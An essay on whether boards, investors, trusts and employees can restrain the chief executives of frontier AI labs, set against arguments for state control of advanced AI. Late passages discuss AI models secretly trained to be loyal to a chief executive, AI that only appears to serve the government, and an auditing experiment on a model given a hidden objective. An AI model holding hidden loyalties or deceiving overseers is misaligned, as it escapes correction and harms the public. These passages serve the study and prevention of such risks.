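# Whether boards, investors and employees can restrain the chief executive of a frontier AI company

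## Who can overrule the chief executive of an AI company

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. The chief executive of such a company normally decides what it trains, when it releases a model and who may use it. Directors, investors and employees have some hold over the chief executive, as does, at some labs, a charity or trust whose job is to guard the company's mission. The strength of that hold matters to the debate over state control, meaning development of the most advanced AI by or under the command of a national government. Some advocates of state control argue that private checks are too weak to contain a chief executive who commands a decisive technology. This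 section starts with company law because it determines who may give orders to whom.

### What a board does and who chooses it

Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and supervises the chief executive. In the United States, state law sets the details. Many large companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery specialises in company disputes. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the company's founding document (its certificate of incorporation, or charter) says otherwise. The chief executive is an officer, and the bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers hold their posts.

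Under ordinary bylaws, a majority of the directors present at a meeting can dismiss the chief executive without a trial or a shareholder vote. The meeting is valid if a majority of all directors attend. On a board of seven, four directors can meet and three of them can make the decision, unless the charter or bylaws require more. Directors can also act in writing without meeting, but only if all of them consent, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block the dismissal by refusing to sign.

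The most influential shareholders in a young technology company are usually venture capital firms. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how these investors usually insist on board seats and preferred shares with extra rights in return for funding a risky business. Their board seats give them a say in budgets, any sale of the company, and the hiring and firing of senior managers.

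Even a majority shareholder cannot choose a company's officers directly. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015), a legal commentary, reports that the Court of Chancery struck down one majority holder's attempt to do so. Shareholders may write bylaws about how the board makes decisions, but they may not use bylaws to make particular business decisions themselves. A shareholder who wants a different chief executive therefore needs a different board. This is rarely hard for a majority holder, who can normally remove any director with or without a reason. Directors cannot remove one another, and Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* traces a recent restatement of that rule to a 2010 case, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*. A chief executive who is dismissed by the board can therefore remain a director.

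These rules conflict when the chief executive is also the majority shareholder. *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013), a Court of Chancery opinion, describes one such dispute. Eldon Klaassen was chief executive of Allegro and held most of its voting power, but the board replaced him with Raymond Hood. Klaassen then signed a written consent, which lets shareholders vote without a meeting, to remove two directors and fill three board seats. He sued to establish that he was still chief executive, while the board's side argued that his consent had no effect. In principle, Klaassen and the directors could remove each other, and a good deal depended on who acted first and how carefully.

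A charter can limit a majority shareholder's power to remove directors. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can by default remove them only for cause. If the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. This second rule prevents Anthropic's founders from voting out, without cause, the directors chosen by the company's trust. A charter can also limit the board's power to remove the chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported that at SpaceX, only the holders of a class of shares that Musk controls can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director.

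### Formal power and usable power

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) distinguishes between having a legal right to intervene and using it. The standard example is November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him but lacked the cooperation of people whom no statute required to give it.

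*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the term "superstakeholders" for those outside the traditional circle of shareholders who have a large stake in a startup's future profits. Examples include employees with equity and a technology giant that supplies both money and computing power. AI startups are unusually dependent on scarce researchers and on the resources of big technology companies. If both groups side with the chief executive, the directors can outvote the chief executive but still lose the people and resources the company needs. The chapter criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for designing their structures to resist pressure from profit-minded shareholders but not from superstakeholders.

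A board's legal powers are a poor guide to what it can do. To dismiss a chief executive, a board also needs a successor who will take the job, staff who will work for the successor, and funders and suppliers who will stay. It probably also needs reasons it can give in public. People without formal rights can also have influence, such as employees who have no vote on who runs the company but can resign together.

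### To learn, to block, to replace

Restraint is the power, against the chief executive's will, to learn what the company is doing, block a decision, or replace the chief executive. People often use words like "oversight" or "accountability" for all three, which makes a committee with a right to see test results sound much like one with a right to stop a launch.

A board's power to learn about the company is limited in practice because directors get most of their information from officers and employees, who work for the chief executive. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith. The rule is sensible, since directors cannot inspect everything themselves, but it means that a badly informed board can be legally blameless. Outsiders know even less than the board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well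 a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

A board can pass a resolution blocking a particular act, such as training or releasing a model, without removing the chief executive. Delaware law also lets a board delegate nearly all of its authority over the business to a committee, so a safety committee with a binding veto is legally simple to create. Without one, the decision tends to stay with management. Under OpenAI's internal framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision that a model is safe enough to release, although a committee of the company's nonprofit parent can halt the release. Anthropic's position is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

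The power to replace the chief executive is the most drastic of the three, and much of its value comes from the threat of using it. A chief executive who knows that the board can find a successor will listen to it on smaller matters. But this power is a poor substitute for the powers to learn what is happening and to block decisions. Directors who can dismiss a chief executive but cannot learn what is happening will act late or on the wrong facts, and dismissal is a clumsy way to stop one product launch. Someone who can learn but neither block nor replace can only object, leave or tell others. So any check on a chief executive, whether a trust or an employees' petition, has to be judged on all three powers and on whether its holders could use each one in a crisis.

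### Shares, votes and founder control

Shareholders' control of a company may not match how much of it they own. Under the Delaware Code, each share has one vote by default, but a company's charter can give some shares many votes and others none. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by strategic business partners.

SpaceX shows how far extra votes can stretch. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists about 8.25 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion Class B shares, which carry ten. Class B thus makes up 39% of the shares and casts about 87% of the votes:

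5.33 × 10 ÷ (5.33 × 10 + 8.25) ≈ 0.87

Founder control is any arrangement that gives founders most of the votes regardless of how much of the company they own, even if they have invested nothing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its stock market listing, provides for a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. If the founder is also the chief executive and the votes extend to most board seats, founder control weakens the board's power to replace the chief executive, who chooses most of its members.

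Stock exchanges normally require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, meaning directors without close ties to the company, and independent committees to set executive pay and nominate new directors. If one person or group holds more than half the votes, the company counts as a "controlled company" and may skip those requirements. *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the only independent committee SpaceX must still have is an audit committee, made up entirely of independent directors.

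The exemption is optional, and companies differ in how they use it. Meta qualifies because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes, yet most of its directors are independent. Reuters cites a 2024 study that found boards with a majority of insiders at only 3% to 4% of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. An independent director at a controlled company can ask awkward questions, which helps the board get information, but usually keeps the seat only as long as the controlling shareholder is content.

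### Companies with a mission written in

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

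The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions make this balancing duty hard to enforce. Directors owe members of the public no duty on account of the public benefit, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue them for failing to balance. Only shareholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares can bring such a case. For a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. According to Open Casebook, a collection of law-school texts, ordinary Delaware companies have no such minimum for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf.

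Listing greatly lowers that threshold for a company as valuable as a frontier lab. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when a 2% stake would have been worth about $19 billion. The company completed its listing on November 20, 2026, at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, roughly 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, meet the test. A small fund or a group of wealthy individuals could hold that many.

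Even a plaintiff who gets into court would find the case hard to win. A director satisfies the balancing duty with any decision that is informed, free of personal interest, and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Nearly any reasoned choice between safety and revenue would pass. The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Of the three powers, the form adds only a small right for shareholders to learn, and gives nobody a new right to block or replace. It mainly protects directors from legal challenge. They can hold back a profitable model without having to show that shareholders will gain from the decision, and they are almost as safe if they release it.

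The corporate form does not determine who sits on the board, so both companies have added their own arrangements for choosing directors. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general police them. The Foundation appoints and removes the directors of the commercial company, so investors can buy a large stake in OpenAI without gaining a vote on who supervises its chief executive.

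Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors through a special class of shares with no economic rights. It is a purpose trust, which means its trustees pursue a stated purpose and don't serve anyone's financial interest. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can sue them for managing it badly. A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries, so it is unclear who would hold its trustees accountable.

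Mission guardians are directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may put the company's mission before profit. No body of mission guardians elects directors at Meta or SpaceX. At SpaceX, Musk's Class B shares let him elect most of the board, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of all votes after the listing at about 82%. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the relevant board is Alphabet's.

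| Company, December 2026 | Who elects the directors | Who holds most votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, all of them | The Foundation, on the choice of directors; it owns 26% of the equity |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, four of seven; shareholders, the other three | The founders, with 50.1% on general matters |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together |
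| Meta | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Class B shareholders, a majority; all shareholders, the rest | Elon Musk, founder and chief executive, with about 82% at the listing |

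## The case that private checks are too weak and the state should take control

The best-known argument for state control of advanced AI comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, forecasts superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, by about 2030. The essay *IV. The Project* argues for a government project. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he has since made the series the investment thesis of a hedge fund managing more than $1.5 billion.

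### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner sees superintelligence primarily as a military technology. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. The head of a lab that built such a system would control something comparable to a nuclear arsenal and might be able to overthrow the US government. Employees could not prevent this by walking out, because AI would by then do most of their work.

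He thinks neither "random CEOs" nor "random nonprofit boards" should have the nuclear button, so a lab could not satisfy him by appointing directors more committed to its mission. He contrasts company boards and chief executives with the institutions that restrain governments, such as constitutions, courts and generals' readiness to refuse illegal orders. He argues that these have lasted for hundreds of years, while the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably a reference to OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman. He adds that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that Americans do not guard against this by letting companies keep their own nuclear arsenals.

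The argument has seven premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon of its day. (Technology)
2. If a private lab builds it, the chief executive could use it alone, even against the government. (Private checks)
3. Boards, trusts and staff could not stop that. (Private checks)
4. No unelected person or board should hold such power. (A value)
5. Constitutions, courts and military norms have long restrained armed governments. (The state)
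6. The same institutions would restrain a government that had superintelligence. (The state)
7. Regulating private labs would not be enough. (The state)
8. So the government should command the development of superintelligence. (Conclusion)

Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on the inference from a government armed with bombs to one armed with superintelligence, and he offers little support for it beyond the long record. He accepts that regulation might suit slow progress, but argues against it because he expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. He compares the decisions this would force on people to those of a war.

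The weakness of private governance is only one of his reasons for wanting state control. He also argues that no company can keep Chinese spies from stealing its models, and that competing labs will not slow down for safety unless someone coordinates them. He thinks the spying alone is almost enough to require a government project. Even if a lab found a way to restrain its chief executive, these other two arguments would still stand.

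Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the government will take charge once officials grasp the stakes, starting between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has only just begun. But elsewhere in the essay he recommends a government project as the only sane option. The forecast could come true without supporting the recommendation, since a frightened government might take over a technology it has no good way to restrain. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this. He is not confident that a government project would be competent, and he complains that hardly anyone has worked out its checks and balances.

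The project might also leave the companies in private hands. Labs and cloud providers could work for the Department of Defense much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government. Aschenbrenner admits that this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since contractors make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. The chief executives could keep their jobs, but someone outside the company could give them orders.

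### Testimony from inside the labs

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. Their report gives details about the labs that Aschenbrenner leaves vague. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company". Another researcher thought that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, might one day be the only person who knew about its most advanced work, because AI agents would be doing the research.

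Harris and Harris also found that outsiders struggle to learn what the labs are doing. Researchers and officials told them that some labs use their policy teams to filter what the government hears, and forbid technical staff to talk to officials directly. This testimony is anonymous, and some current OpenAI employees rejected the harsh view of the board. But dozens of researchers and officials complained about the filtering, so their complaint is harder to dismiss than one researcher's opinion of the directors.

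The brothers trust the state less than Aschenbrenner does. They see concentration of power as no less a problem for a national project than for a private lab, and write that the checks American democracy depends on "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". A political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Checks also take time, which a project racing China would not have, and require people to share information that the project would want to keep secret.

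Most of the energy, defense and security specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government to high-level supervision and to close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The labs would still do the technical work. The brothers say an American project is much more likely than a Chinese one to have checks and public oversight. That may well be true, but anyone arguing that state control would improve accountability has to compare the project with a private American lab.

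### Calls for public command in 2026

In a television interview in November 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked who had elected him and Altman. He replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, several people argued that the public should have a say because these executives are unelected.

Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, objected to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the future of AI. On June 18, 2026, he introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from his office, describes a seven-member commission that would vote the shares and use them to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list from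 Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

This would make the government a half-owner, which falls short of state control, and company law would limit its power. Half the votes can defeat a shareholder resolution but cannot pass one, and shareholders do not decide when to release a model. Sanders also wants the government to have equal representation on each company's board. Public directors with half the seats could block board approval, but at most labs management can launch a product without it. To dismiss the chief executive or take over launch decisions, the public directors would need at least one other director's vote. The government's power would also depend heavily on whether the tax applied to founders' special voting shares, such as Anthropic's.

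In June, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders agreed with the senator that the concentration of power among tech oligarchs was the most urgent risk from AI, but they preferred another remedy. In August they went further than he had, proposing in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) that the government take over both companies if investors abandon them. Research would move into something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and public utilities would run the data centers. Anthropic completed its stock market listing in November, which suggests that investors have not abandoned it yet.

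Schneier and Sanders argue that both labs began as a response to irresponsible corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. Both labs are supposed to put mission before profit, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that anyone believes they do. They also describe the leading models as near-commodities, with free competitors only months behind, and call the goal of replacing humans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, "fanciful". If they are right, no chief executive is about to command a decisive weapon, and the first premise of Aschenbrenner's case is false. The two sides propose similar institutions but hold opposite beliefs about the technology, so their agreement supports state control less than it seems to.

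The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, is closer to Aschenbrenner on the danger, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted with. He also objects that people outside the labs cannot tell whether those inside are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. Charles Jennings, who once worked in a commercial AI lab affiliated with Caltech, had already called for federal ownership in an essay that Portside reposted as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. He repeated his distrust of "a few hypercompetitive CEOs" in *What AI nationalization could really look like*.

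Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, made a narrower point during Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over military uses of its models. *Anthropic and Alignment* contrasts Amodei, whom nobody elected, with a department that answers to an elected president. This contrast supports public control over how the military uses AI more than it supports state ownership of the labs. Thompson added, in a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy the company. Like Aschenbrenner's main claim, that is a prediction about what governments do.

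Even Altman has some sympathy with the case for state control. In *Sam Altman wonders*, Cassel quotes him as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", although Altman does not think it likely.

### Amoral drift

Some legal scholars doubt that private governance can work but do not conclude that the state should take over. They draw on "amoral drift", a term Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced in 2017 to describe how public companies shed their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that the process starts when a bidder offers to buy a company and run it in a more profitable but harmful way. Each shareholder weighs the price against the harm, but counts the harm only to the extent that their own vote might decide the outcome.

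Suppose a shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent the harm a takeover would cause, but has only a one in 100,000 chance of casting the deciding vote. The harm then counts for one cent in his decision, and almost any premium will persuade him to sell. Directors who want to keep control know this and adopt the harmful strategy before a bidder appears. Many directors also believe, wrongly according to Hart and Zingales, that they have a legal duty to maximize shareholder value.

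Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in a *Harvard Business Review* article published in December 2023, shortly after Altman's return to OpenAI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* extends it to superstakeholders such as employees with equity. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff sold shares to an investor at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Employees with that much to gain have good reason to resist a cautious board.

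The chapter finds problems with each remedy it considers. A company could pay its staff in shares that depend on safety, but the board would normally measure safety, and it may itself have drifted from that goal. Such shares also tend to pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. A company could also issue bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its mission, but too few investors would buy them to fund a frontier lab. Employees and investors who think the risks are exaggerated can go to a less careful rival. The chapter concludes that citizens who take the threat seriously should not leave it to private arrangements. This supports public action of some kind, but not specifically public ownership.

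Amoral drift, in which a company's leaders give way to market pressure, is also a different danger from the one Aschenbrenner describes, in which a leader becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. A remedy for the first can make the second worse. Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder protect a company's mission by moving power from ordinary shareholders to the board or a controlling shareholder. Giving founders control can fend off a hostile bidder, but it also makes investors less able to restrain the founders.

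### Would the state's checks be stronger?

Even if private checks are as weak as critics say, state control is justified only if the state's checks on the same power would be stronger. Otherwise, superintelligence would pass from a badly restrained chief executive to a government that is no better restrained and already has an army and a police force.

The long record of constitutional government is real evidence, but it comes from a world in which rulers needed other people to carry out their orders. Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the state's checks. If AI can do the work of a lab's researchers, it can presumably do much of the work of soldiers and officials too, and their power to refuse would shrink as the researchers' would. His nuclear comparison has a similar weakness. A bomb is little use for governing a country, whereas Harris and Harris think that whoever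 controlled a superintelligence might be able to reshape the world directly. Secrecy is also a problem. By Aschenbrenner's account, neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, though he would have the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

The state can also restrain a private lab from outside, a check that a state project would lack. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how this check could fail. The top labs are now within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, that small lead could become an enormous gap in capability. The police and the military might then depend on the leading company's AI for protection, even against that same AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the government would be relying on AI that only appeared to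 serve it.

Cotra accepts that private companies should not have the power of nation states, but she does not propose state control. She would require labs to sell any model they use internally, so that no company could keep its best system to itself. She would also require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. A third party would verify that labs met both requirements. A government model that obeyed one official would be just as dangerous as a company model with the wrong loyalties.

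Other opponents of nationalisation are motivated more by distrust of the government than by trust in the labs. *What AI nationalization could really look like* warns that a federal AI agency could become slow or politicized, fall under the industry's influence, or be used as a weapon by an administration hostile to civil liberties. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, would rather have the state as referee than as the main player.

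The argument from elections is stronger. Even if public and private checks were equally strong, voters would have a better claim than investors to choose who holds the power. But the next election restrains officials only if they cannot use superintelligence to avoid or manipulate it.

The dispute therefore turns on several questions of fact:

- Could a chief executive use a lab's best model against the government without help from anyone else, and would the board or the authorities find out in time?
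- Did OpenAI's board fail in 2023 because private checks are weak in general, or because of faults that another company could avoid? One failure at one company cannot settle this.
- Will one lab get far enough ahead to overpower the state, or will its rivals stay close behind?
- Could legislators, judges and inspectors learn enough about a secret government project, and act quickly enough, to block a decision or remove the person in charge?
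- Could public authorities inspect private labs and block dangerous decisions without taking command of them? If so, private checks could be weak and state control still unnecessary.

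## The case that companies can be built to restrain their leaders

People who think a company can restrain its own chief executive disagree about who or what would do it. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust rely on overseers with no financial stake in the company, while two Harvard scholars want investors to be able to dismiss such overseers. Researchers who study coups think the staff a leader needs matter more, and a writer at UCLA thinks the leader's own convictions matter more than any structure. Most of them are cautious about today's arrangements, and some fear an all-powerful chief executive as much as Aschenbrenner does.

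### Guardians with no money at stake

In September 2023, Anthropic explained why it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It concluded that company law gives directors an incentive to favour shareholders' financial interests, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves to some extent by bargaining over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge for the harm the company does to it.

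Economists call such effects on outsiders, such as pollution from a factory, externalities. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve the public less well the larger a company's externalities are. It thought the externalities of AI might be larger than those of any earlier technology, and that the laws and norms that limit other risky industries had not caught up. The public benefit corporation form lets directors weigh the public's interests, and the trust is supposed to give them an incentive to do so. Anthropic calls the trustees "a different kind of stockholder" because they choose most of the board and gain nothing from the company's profits.

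Anthropic gave the trustees a role in extreme events and did not expect them to interfere in daily decisions. It believes that safety and commercial success usually go together, since safety research requires frontier models and building those models requires revenue. But the trustees could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test a new model carefully for catastrophic risks, even when rushing to market would pay better.

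The trust's designers also tried to keep the trustees both independent and accountable, as *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. John Morley, who teaches law at Yale, wrote it with David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three advised Anthropic on the trust, so they are describing their own work. Trustees serve one-year terms, so that their peers regularly reconsider them, and can ask the company for information, with some exceptions. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, which the paper calls "a kind of failsafe". The required majority grows over time because the lawyers think commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

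Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted a trust that nobody could easily undo when the stakes were high, but also expected to get some of the details wrong. It called the trust an experiment and was not yet ready to recommend it to other companies.

Companies usually rely on shareholders to stop managers from serving themselves. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), a paper in economic theory, argues that an organization's purpose can substitute for that control, partly by giving employees a reason to work toward the same goal. But this seems to work best when managers share the purpose. It offers less protection against a chief executive who has given up on the mission, or who believes nobody else can fulfil it.

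Critics doubt that Anthropic's trustees could win a dispute with the company or its shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that shareholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent. It also notes that the trust agreement gives the company and its larger long-term shareholders the power to enforce the trust. The trustees therefore depend partly on the people they may have to oppose.

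Anthropic's argument is also incomplete. It justifies protecting directors from shareholders, but a director whom shareholders cannot influence may still defer to the chief executive. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before they appoint new ones. A trustee who owns no shares has no financial reason to defer, but may still admire the chief executive, share his view of the mission or rely on his staff for the facts.

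### Guardians whom investors can remove

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that the guardians of a company's mission may do too much, and damage both the mission and the investors. They also accept what they call the standard critique, that guardians will give way to investors, business partners, founders and employees with shares.

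Their reasoning starts from a conflict that OpenAI and Anthropic built into themselves. Each raises billions of dollars from investors who want a return, then lets guardians whom those investors did not choose decide how much of that return to give up. The founders of such a company do not trust directors chosen by investors to look after the public. But the company then needs a way to keep the guardians working for the public, and the two usual methods fail.

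Companies can reward directors for profit because they can measure it, but benefit to humanity has no agreed measure, so no bonus or share award can tie a guardian's interests to it. The other usual way to control directors is to dismiss them, but if guardians choose their own successors, nobody else can replace them. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals", meaning people who act for others but don't answer to them. They have only their own judgment to guide them, and may do too much as easily as too little.

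Fried and Reiter consider guardians successful if they advance the mission, even if investors lose money. They use the term "double trouble" for guardians who harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They know of only three companies where guardians can override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit, and they find double trouble at two of them. At the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, guardians tried to end sales in Israel, and the parent company, Unilever, lost billions in market value before making those sales permanent. At OpenAI, the dismissal of Altman nearly wiped out the investors, but he returned, most of the directors left, and some safety-minded researchers later started competing companies. Anthropic, the third, has had no such crisis.

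Fried and Reiter recommend a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders remove mission guardians or end their powers. They call it a kill switch, and the failsafe in Anthropic's trust is one. They expect it to work mainly as a threat. Directors chosen by the trust know that shareholders could remove them and the trustees, so they avoid steps that nearly all shareholders would think unreasonable. Fried and Reiter expect that most shareholders would not want to stop the guardians if humanity were really in danger. Even those who did might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. The switch should therefore threaten reckless guardians much more than responsible ones.

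This assumes that shareholders can tell a prudent guardian from one who has panicked. That will be hardest when it matters most, because a guardian who halts a release over a danger that has not yet appeared looks much the same from outside in either case. Shareholders would have to judge on partial information, while every week of delay cost them money.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch would "substantially degrade guardians’ ability to protect society". Guardians who can lose their posts for angering investors have less power to pursue the mission and are more likely to do too little. Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two labs can do much good, because labs without guardians will take up any profitable work that the others abandon. They do not know whether it is good for society that investors cannot remove OpenAI's guardians. Their case for the switch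 is therefore stronger as advice to investors than as a plan for public safety.

They also do not expect OpenAI's present guardians to repeat the events of 2023 soon. OpenAI presumably chose the new directors because it expected them to behave differently. Rival labs have caught up, so holding back OpenAI alone would achieve less, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. But people and circumstances change, and the guardians at Ben & Jerry's settled their conflicts with Unilever privately for about two decades before the crisis. Fried also sees a way for OpenAI to weaken its guardians without a crisis. He told Fortune (2026) that if the structure hindered a stock market listing at a reasonable price, the company might ask the state attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement with OpenAI.

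Fried and Reiter concede that two failures are a small sample. The evidence from OpenAI can also be interpreted in other ways. Safety was apparently only part of the directors' reason for dismissing Altman, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be today if they had not dismissed him. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

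A kill switch also has different effects depending on who can use it. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter considered its use by outside investors. They noted that Anthropic's seven co-founders each seemed to own slightly less than 2% of the company, or just under 14% together. If each share carried one vote and the required majority was above about 86%, the founders could have blocked the switch and protected the trust from other investors. Anthropic had not published the required majority. In an October post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) reported finding no kill switch in the company's charter and presumed that it was in the unpublished trust agreement.

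The share structure that Anthropic set out in October for its planned stock market listing changes who might use the power to overrule its trust. After a close reading of the company's registration statement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders, who include the chief executive, and the employees can together overrule the trust. A rule meant to protect investors from trustees who overreach could therefore help the chief executive, whom the trustees are supposed to restrain.

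### The people a leader needs

Employees, unlike trustees and shareholders, carry out a chief executive's orders and can refuse to do so. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes leaders' dependence on other people as one of the most important limits on power in history. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the two most senior officials at the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and whistleblowers make it riskier for companies to break the law.

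A frontier lab also needs a large skilled staff. Suppose a chief executive wanted a model that appeared to serve its users and obey the law but was secretly loyal to him. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that this would be very difficult to do without anyone noticing, because it would take a great deal of technical work. The chief executive would need many people to help or look away, and any of them could expose the plan.

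Employees have a different kind of power from a board. They learn about a plan because they are asked to work on it, and they can block it by refusing. They cannot formally replace the chief executive, but they can make the company unable to function while he stays.

Davidson and colleagues do not expect this check to last unless companies work to preserve it. Like Aschenbrenner, they think AI could replace the researchers who might refuse. They also think employees would struggle to stop a chief executive from demanding private, unmonitored access to the best models. Much of their advice to companies is about keeping other people involved.

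Davidson and colleagues recommend strong, independent boards, and they want employees to keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them. They would also divide the work of developing a model. One team might write the rules for its behavior, another turn those rules into training data and a third train it, so that no one person could easily give it a secret loyalty. Several people would review all the code used in development, and the company could require more than one person's permission to use a model without safeguards. These controls would have to bind even the most senior executives, whom they consider the greatest threat.

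Other measures would help more people learn what a lab is doing. Davidson and colleagues want many employees, outside experts and legislators from all major parties to know how capable a lab's internal models are, who is using them and for what. They want whistleblowers to have secure channels and protection from retaliation. They also want the models to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup.

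Proponents of this view would give auditors access to a model's training data as well as the finished model. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not. An auditor who sees only what the public sees may therefore miss a model's secret loyalty.

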